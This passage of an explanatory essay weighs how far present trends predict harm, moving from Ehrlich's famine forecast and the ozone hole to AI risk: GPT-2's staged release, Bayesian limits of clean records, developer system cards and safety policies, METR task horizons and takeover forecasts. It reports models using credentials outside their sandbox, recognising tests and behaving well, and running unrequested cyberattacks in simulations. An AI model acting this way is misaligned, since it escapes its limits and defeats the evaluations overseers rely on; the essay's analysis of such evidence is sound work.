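The change in farming that Ehrlich missed had begun long before his book. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist, started breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944 and eventually produced short, sturdy varieties that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India, which had suffered two severe droughts in a row, bought 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had projected the demand for food without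 adequately accounting for what determined the supply.

His book does not seem to have been a self-defeating warning. It did alarm people, and governments and foundations put more money into family planning in the years that followed. Some of what governments did was cruel. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force. But birth control could not have prevented a famine in the 1970s, because young children eat so little that fewer births in 1972 would have saved little food by 1975. The new wheat did help prevent one, and Indian farmers were growing it before the book was published. Farmers and plant breeders were responding to hunger itself and to earlier warnings.

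The wording of the forecast rules out this defence in any case. Ehrlich said that the point of no return had already passed, not that people would starve unless somebody acted. Four decades later he and his wife Anne defended the book for having alerted people to the problem, and called it, if anything, too optimistic about the future. They may be right that a growing population does lasting damage to the environment, but that is a different harm over a longer period, and it does not make the forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s correct.

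In terms of the car, Ehrlich was right that it would keep going and wrong that there was a cliff ahead.

### Four tests of a path

How far anyone can trust a projection depends on whether the people or things that drive the hazard respond to warnings, how long their response takes to have an effect, whether the process feeds itself, and how well somebody understands the mechanism:

| Case | Responds to warnings? | Delay before action takes effect | Feeds itself? | Mechanism understood at the time? |
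|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 YR4 | No | Years, for a mission to deflect it | No | Almost completely |
| Covid-19 | Yes, within weeks | One to three weeks | Yes | In part |
| Ozone loss | Yes, over about fifteen years | Decades | No, though demand for CFCs grew with the economy | In outline, but not over the poles |
| Famine in the 1970s | Yes, and partly before Ehrlich's book | A few years for seed, decades for population | Population growth does | For population, but not for harvests |

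A hazard's path is easiest to project when nothing on it can react. Where people can react, a forecaster has to estimate whether they will see the danger in time, believe it is real and be able to do something about it. In early 2020 most Americans changed their behaviour only after the virus was spreading around them, in time to slow the epidemic but not to prevent it. The ozone treaty needed a warning, a striking discovery and an affordable substitute, and the next hazard may not come with all three.

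A long delay makes the near future easier to predict and harder to change. In 1990 a chemist could confidently predict that chlorine would stay high for decades, because the CFCs were already in the air. When the delay is short, people can wait longer before acting, provided they are watching the right measurement. But even a two-week delay is dangerous when infections double every four days, because they will have grown more than elevenfold before anyone sees the effect of a new measure.

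A process that feeds itself can grow very fast, but it always runs into some limit. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and population growth slows when food runs short or parents choose to have fewer children. The fact that exponential growth must end is reassuring only if the limit comes before the harm. Covid-19 would have reached its natural limit only after infecting a large share of the population, far more than enough to fill the hospitals.

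A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a trend can say what would change it. Without that knowledge, a smooth curve through past figures is weak evidence, as it was for the famine Ehrlich predicted and for anyone who extended the rising impact probability of 2024 YR4. When the mechanism is poorly understood, a forecaster should widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions, because any surprise could be good or bad. Harvests turned out better than Ehrlich expected, whereas the Antarctic ozone hole was worse than the models had predicted.

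## Does a harmless system today show that the danger from AI is low?

One of the first public warnings about a language model concerned harm that, like Ehrlich's famine, never came. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a program OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it maliciously, for example to generate fake news stories, so it released only a much smaller version for researchers.

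The next day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that most academics who worked on language processing disapproved. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI must be after publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

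OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next was about a quarter. By August OpenAI had also released a half-size version. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model in November, with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. By then OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse. It had also found that people could adapt the model for misuse and that its text was hard to detect.

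Withholding the full GPT-2 model at first does not explain why it did no harm, because anyone could download it from November 2019. So the warning about GPT-2 was unlike the one about the ozone layer, which helped prevent the harm it predicted.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, never thought GPT-2 was dangerous. When OpenAI hosted a dinner in 2019 to discuss what the model might lead to, he went as Google's representative, planning to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that GPT-2 harmed nobody, but that he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was too incompetent to do harm, and the people who worried about what later models could do were right to worry.

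OpenAI also wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in November it added that misuse would become more likely if the output became more reliable and coherent. GPT-2's clean record could not refute either statement, since both were about better models.

Carlini's story shows that he concluded too much from GPT-2's harmlessness. He tells it with hindsight, so it doesn't show how worried a reasonable person should have been in 2019, and plenty of technologies start out weak and never become dangerous. A short calculation can show how much he overestimated what GPT-2's harmlessness proved.

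### How much can a weak system show?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence comes in. Suppose that in 2019 someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a path to catastrophe. Call this hypothesis D, for danger. The evidence, E, is that GPT-2 does no harm. If D is false, E is certain. If D is true, E is still very likely, because the first weak systems on a dangerous path would be harmless as well. Allowing a 5% chance that such a path would already have led to visible harm, the likelihood of E is 0.95, and the rule gives

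P(D given E) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 9.5%

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary histories, 100 of which end in a catastrophe caused by AI. GPT-2 does no harm in 95 of those 100 and in all of the other 900. An observer who sees a harmless GPT-2 is therefore in one of 995 histories, 95 of which end in catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe has fallen only from 10% to about 9.5%, so the observer has learned almost nothing, just as passengers half a mile from the edge learn almost nothing about the driver from being unhurt.

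The starting figure of 10% is invented, but other starting figures would also change little. Someone who began at 50% would end at 48.7%, and someone who began at 1% would end at 0.95%. GPT-2's harmlessness therefore could not settle their disagreement. It also didn't support the more worried person, who would have needed some other reason for starting at 50%.

The many harmless models released since GPT-2 can together be much stronger evidence of safety than any one of them, but only if their results are largely independent. Suppose each model had an independent 5% chance of revealing a dangerous path if there was one. Ten harmless models would then lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 6%, and fifty would lower it to below 1%. But if the early models were all harmless because they were too weak, the second and third add very little to the first. Harmlessness becomes better evidence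 as models improve, because weakness stops being a good explanation of why nothing has gone wrong.

### When does a clean record count?

A clean record is good evidence when a dangerous path would probably have shown signs by now. Suppose a test finds trouble 70% of the time if the path is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is not. Starting again from 10%, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 4%, and a bad result raises it to 28%:

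| Evidence | Likelihood if the path is dangerous | Likelihood if it is not | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 does no harm | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |
| The test finds nothing | 30% | 80% | 4% |
| The test finds trouble | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| The test finds nothing, but a dangerous model would often recognise it and behave well | 75% | 80% | 9.4% |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to test its models for one danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research itself. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company gave each model a set of research tasks. If a model failed them, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked the abilities it would probably need to speed up research meaningfully. By July 2026, Opus 5 had passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. On one task it made a piece of code run 449 times faster, and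 Anthropic considers a 300-fold speedup equal to 40 hours of human effort.

Anthropic still reports these test results but no longer relies on them, because they are reassuring only while models fail the tests. Passing does not prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 in their daily work and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%,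 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

Mythos 5.2 is also the most capable of the three, so a lack of capability can't explain the improvement. This is the sort of progress one would expect from LeCun's comparison with the turbojet. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any recent Claude model before it, which Anthropic accepts makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

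If a dangerous model would often recognise the test and behave well, a clean result is nearly as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Using the figures in the table's bottom row, a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.4%, about as little as GPT-2's harmlessness did. A model may also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Opus 5 showed less of this suspicion than some other recent models, and Anthropic thought the problem was unlikely to have seriously undermined its conclusions about the model. Anthropic had based some of the tests on real sessions and its own code, partly to make them harder to recognise.

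Developers also draw on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives that experience as the first of four reasons for thinking that the company's models do not have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Such experience is stronger evidence the more closely a new model resembles the old ones, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

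A harmless model is better evidence about its successor when the step between them is small. The half-size GPT-2 was available for months before the full version, and its record was fair evidence about a model twice as large, but hardly any about models hundreds of times larger. Small steps can give warning of harms that grow gradually, because a little of the harm appears early. But if a harm requires an ability that a model either has or lacks, a long series of harmless steps may give no warning of the step at which that ability appears.

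People can also learn from present evidence if they say in advance what signs they expect. In March 2025, Carlini ranked his worries by how capable a model would have to be to cause each harm. He thought phishing on a huge scale needed models not much better than those of the day, mass surveillance probably needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needed ones quite a bit better. If models improved greatly over the following years and none of these harms occurred, his argument would be much weaker.

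If the lesser harms do occur, they will support the claim that more capable models can do more damage. They will be weaker evidence about extinction, which Carlini describes as just another point on the same spectrum. Phishing takes a criminal and a cheap program that can run nonstop. An AI takeover would require a system to act against the wishes of everyone in charge of it without being stopped, and a rise in phishing is poor evidence that this will happen.

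### What do developers rate when they call a risk low?

Developers publish their judgements of present danger in system cards, which report a model's tests, safeguards and risk ratings at release. Each rating applies to one model with its safeguards in place, and is based on the evidence available at that date.

Anthropic's treatment of weapons shows how much depends on the safeguards. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

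- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- **CB-2:** the model could stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Opus 5 has CB-1 capabilities, so it treats the model as having them as a precaution. But it calls the risk of a catastrophe from known weapons low, though "still not negligible". The rating is low because of the safeguards around the model, including software that blocks dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass that software, and security against theft. Anthropic counts these safeguards as part of the path, so the rating would no longer apply if someone stole Opus 5 and removed them.

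The judgement that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2 rests more on the model's own shortcomings. It matched or slightly beat the restricted Mythos 5 on several automated tests. But Anthropic gave both models 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a campaign that would produce 30 protein designs, and Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run. In the other it delivered none because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

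This looks like a fault that developers might soon fix, which would make it poor evidence about later models. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, as of September, the new model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic rates separately the risk that its own models, by acting in misaligned ways, help to bring about a catastrophe. The harm need not be immediate. Anthropic includes the case in which a model that people rely on heavily takes some action now that makes a global catastrophe much more likely later. The ratings through 2026 come from a February report by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from the sources already named for the other models:

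| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic says it changed "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after companies disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Opus 5 had not changed since July, but Anthropic had better evidence in September, like the passenger in the front seat who can see that the driver is asleep.

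None of these ratings covers future models, and the rating of Opus 5 has no probability or period. A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. The difference matters because developers release so many models. Between Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, the company released at least six models or pairs of models, a pace of about twelve a year. If each carried an independent 0.2% risk of catastrophe, the risk for the year would be about 2.4%. It would be lower if the models shared flaws, because their risks would then overlap.

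Anthropic usually assesses a new model by asking what has changed since the last one. It rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" partly because the model seemed no more worrying than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he likes this approach but fears that the company will dismiss each small change in turn and keep an old argument long after it has stopped being credible. The danger could then become large even if each model seemed little worse than the one before.

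Mowshowitz also asks what result in the weapons and cyber tests would have changed Anthropic's mind. A test can't support a rating that no result would have changed. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, so does METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, although it questioned the methods of the August risk report.

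### Are frontier models still harmless?

Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, are no longer harmless in the way GPT-2 was. The change is clearest in cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies a model's ability as "High" if, for example, the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

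On 5 February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI took the precaution of treating a model it was releasing as High in cybersecurity for the first time. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

These levels describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the danger that remains after safeguards. A company can therefore sell a Critical model to the public. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

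Anthropic's results show how fast such abilities can appear. In the ExploitBench test, a model tries to build a working attack on a version of V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, that has a known flaw. The test covers 41 flaws, and each model gets five attempts at each under two sets of conditions. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, produced two attacks that gave it full power to run its own code. Opus 5, released two months later, produced 99, and the restricted Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and thinks its skill probably comes from general improvement.

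The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

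In March 2025 Carlini wrote about phishing rather than models that could find unknown flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, because he thought the danger of such models too obvious to need an argument. By November 2026 an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was reporting that Mythos 5.2 was roughly twice as good as its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software. He welcomed this because Mozilla repairs the flaws, and each round of work has left fewer and subtler ones. The same ability can help both defenders and attackers, so an increase in it does not by itself mean more harm.

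Attacks on browsers are a long way from human extinction, and AI has so far caused no catastrophe. But GPT-2 was harmless because it could do so little. Fable 5.2 is a version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, and it does no serious damage largely because software blocks dangerous requests and people maintain that software. Anyone who relies on its good record is assuming that those safeguards will hold and that the next model's will be as good.

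### Rules for models that do not exist yet

Developers' safety policies do contain some reasoning about where AI is heading. In a post on version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes the original policy of September 2023 as an attempt to deal with risks that were not present when it was written but could emerge rapidly. At that time, language models did little more than chat. The policy consisted mainly of commitments to introduce certain safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability.

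An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic combined this rule about distance with a rule about when to test again. According to its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, the company had to repeat the tests once a model was notably more capable in risky areas, which it equated with at least four times the effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods), or once six months of improvements had accumulated.

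The two rules protect people only if the gap is large enough for the speed of progress:

distance to the threshold > fastest plausible progress × (time to the next test + time to put safeguards in place)

Suppose models gain up to 2 points a month on some scale, the next test is six months away, and new safeguards take three months to build. A model then needs to be more than 18 points below the threshold for the safeguards to be ready in time. If progress doubles in speed, it needs to be more than 36 points below, so a distance of 20 points that was "sufficiently far" last year is now too short. Like pilots who depend on TCAS, the developer has to allow for a higher closing speed than it has measured so far.

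The older policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not have the required safeguards ready before a model reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic still uses some cruder safety margins. For example, when it released Opus 5.5, it temporarily set its cyber safeguards to block more than they needed to, to allow for jailbreaks (tricks that get around the safeguards). That margin protects against unknown weaknesses in a model already released, but does nothing about the next model.

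The clearest forward-looking rule in Anthropic's policy concerns automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the company reaches the rule's threshold if it "observes or expects" a certain acceleration in AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

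Mowshowitz thinks the current model had already crossed the threshold, which is a doubling in the speed of progress. He reports that Anthropic's best estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling is neither confirmed nor ruled out. The words "or expects" are useful here because they let a developer act without first proving that its model has crossed the threshold. But the developer decides what it expects, and it may have commercial reasons to expect a smaller speedup.

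Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists it among the rules that the company's compliance framework covers. Developers who sign the code define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment. Regulators can later compare these estimates with what happened, which is hard to do with a rating of "low" that doesn't specify a period.

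## How far can the present course of AI be projected?

A developer that estimates when it will have a more dangerous model is projecting its own progress. The car analogy also relies on projecting progress, and on a second projection that people often confuse with the first. Someone who argues that AI's present course leads to catastrophe has to project what AI systems will be able to do, and then show that systems with those abilities would lead to a catastrophe. Researchers have measured AI's abilities for years and can extend the trend, but nobody has measured how those abilities lead to catastrophe, because that has never happened.

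### Task horizons

METR measures a model's ability by its task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve to the results:

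chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L/H)^b)

L is the time the task takes a person, H is the task horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance of success is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a 16-hour task horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours. It also does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person 16 hours, because nearly all the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR timed started each task without knowing the project, like new employees, so someone who already knew it would have been faster.

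A model with a long task horizon can still fail often on shorter tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a task horizon of at least 16 hours, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 4 hours. A curve with b = 1 fits both figures, and on that curve the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

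METR's estimates for leading models rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about two working days in 2026:

| Model | Released | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

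The values up to Opus 4.5 come from estimates that METR (2026) made in January with a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The values also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set, GPT-5's task horizon was 2.3 hours instead of 3.6.

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. We therefore know from the model's result of "at least 16 hours" that it had reached the limit of what those tasks could measure, but not how far beyond that limit it was.

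### From two days' work to a month's

The estimated doubling time of the task horizon depends mainly on which years one counts. In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it had possibly doubled every four months in 2024. The January 2026 estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates returned to about four months.

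Anyone who assumes that the doubling will continue can calculate when models will reach a given task horizon:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, and log₂ of 10.4 is 3.4, so a model would get there after 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 7 doublings. Counting from 16 hours in spring 2026:

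| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

Models would therefore succeed at half of month-long tasks between early 2027 and spring 2028. For year-long tasks, the range widens to between the end of 2027 and 2030, because the dates projected from the three rates move further apart with every doubling.

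The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of METR's data, allows for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The re-analysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

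Multiplying task length by a given factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress after GPT-4 may have been across this easier range. But that range can't explain the rise in the task horizon from 1 hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026, a doubling about every three and a half months.

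*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. On Lewis's view, people can say that one model is better than another but not how much better, so "AI is improving exponentially" is true of a particular measurement and not of ability itself. This objection does not affect the dates in the table, which concern only the measurement, but it undermines the inference that a doubled task horizon means doubled power or danger.

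Growth could also slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. It did not use an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when an S-curve is fitted to only the early part, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. So the measurements do not rule out a ceiling or show where one would be.

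### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose by about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 14 a year from o1 to GPT-6 Astra.

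Progress on this index sped up in 2024 and has been steady since. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's measure, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length doubles every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's figure of four months but only weakly confirms it, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

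Epoch also warns that the speed-up may not be general. It found acceleration on three measures, all weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on those fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) because a computer can check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on another test, which developers had not been targeting.

The main evidence that progress sped up again in 2026 comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from August to October and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as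 fast. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It gave little weight to polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain much of it. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that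 anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models METR saw refute this.

The cause matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. (Cotra also quotes Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, which is more cautious than Mowshowitz's account of it.)

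Such an extrapolation depends heavily on whether the doubling time shrinks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the task horizon takes four months to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach one working year after 16 months, instead of 28 with a constant doubling time, and would mathematically become infinite after 20 months. If each doubling took only 10% less time, it would become infinite after 40 months, and with a constant doubling time it never would. The data are not yet good enough to tell these cases apart. Some limit, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments, would slow progress before the horizon became infinite. METR saw no major obstacle for the next 12 months but said it was not confident of this.

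### Do the tests match real work?

Google and OpenAI have published figures on how AI performs in their own research, and both sets show it succeeding on much shorter tasks than METR's figures do. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible requests. Naam calculates that predictions based on the capability index are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

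A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as test results, it would trail them by about 20 months, which would delay the projected dates without changing the direction. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% figure at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look less like a stall. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rates rose between March and October as follows:

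| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded more often on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks may have changed over that time, and success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

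Both readings can be right, because AI may be getting better at hard tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at easy ones. Which trend matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to leave AI unsupervised needs it to be reliable, but a criminal who can try an attack a hundred times may need only one success.

METR's newer tests showed another weakness in AI models, which did worse on work that called for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also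 fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study is the hard part of research, poor judgement could limit how far AI speeds up its own development.

### What do forecasters expect?

Forecasters who study the same measurements still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do its own research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, models complete tasks several months long by late 2026. The scenario was much too fast on METR's measure, but Mowshowitz says the speed-up of AI research was several months ahead of what it projected.

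METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of having a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He thinks it possible but unlikely that people will permanently lose control of the future that year. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace.

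Mowshowitz also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date a great deal. Assuming nobody acts to slow progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if no system came close to fully automating AI research by the end of 2028.

In September 2026, Yann LeCun still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, disputed that month whether GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. METR's results on judgement give both some support. But they object to claims of general intelligence, and models had already become dangerous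 in cybersecurity without it.

### Why a capability curve gives no probability of catastrophe

Even if everyone agreed that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by the middle of 2027, one person could put the risk of extinction at 50% and another at 0.1% without either being wrong about the curve. The risk for the car is the product of three probabilities. The curve is evidence about whether the car keeps going, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a cliff or whether people will stop in time.

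Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list what else an argument for extinction has to show: that a system would do something harmful with real effects, that the damage would spread widely, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that people would then be unable to survive or recover. They stress that evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the whole sequence. They also argue that faster AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe, because it could improve safeguards as well as the systems that need them.

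Their strictest requirement is separate evidence that a severe disruption would lead to extinction. Financial collapse, regional war or even a global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, since people live in many places and circumstances and some would adapt. A longer task horizon may make a severe disruption more likely, but that is not enough to show that extinction would follow.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

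The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably enough for governments to act on them. They identify three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate and conclude that none works for extinction from AI.

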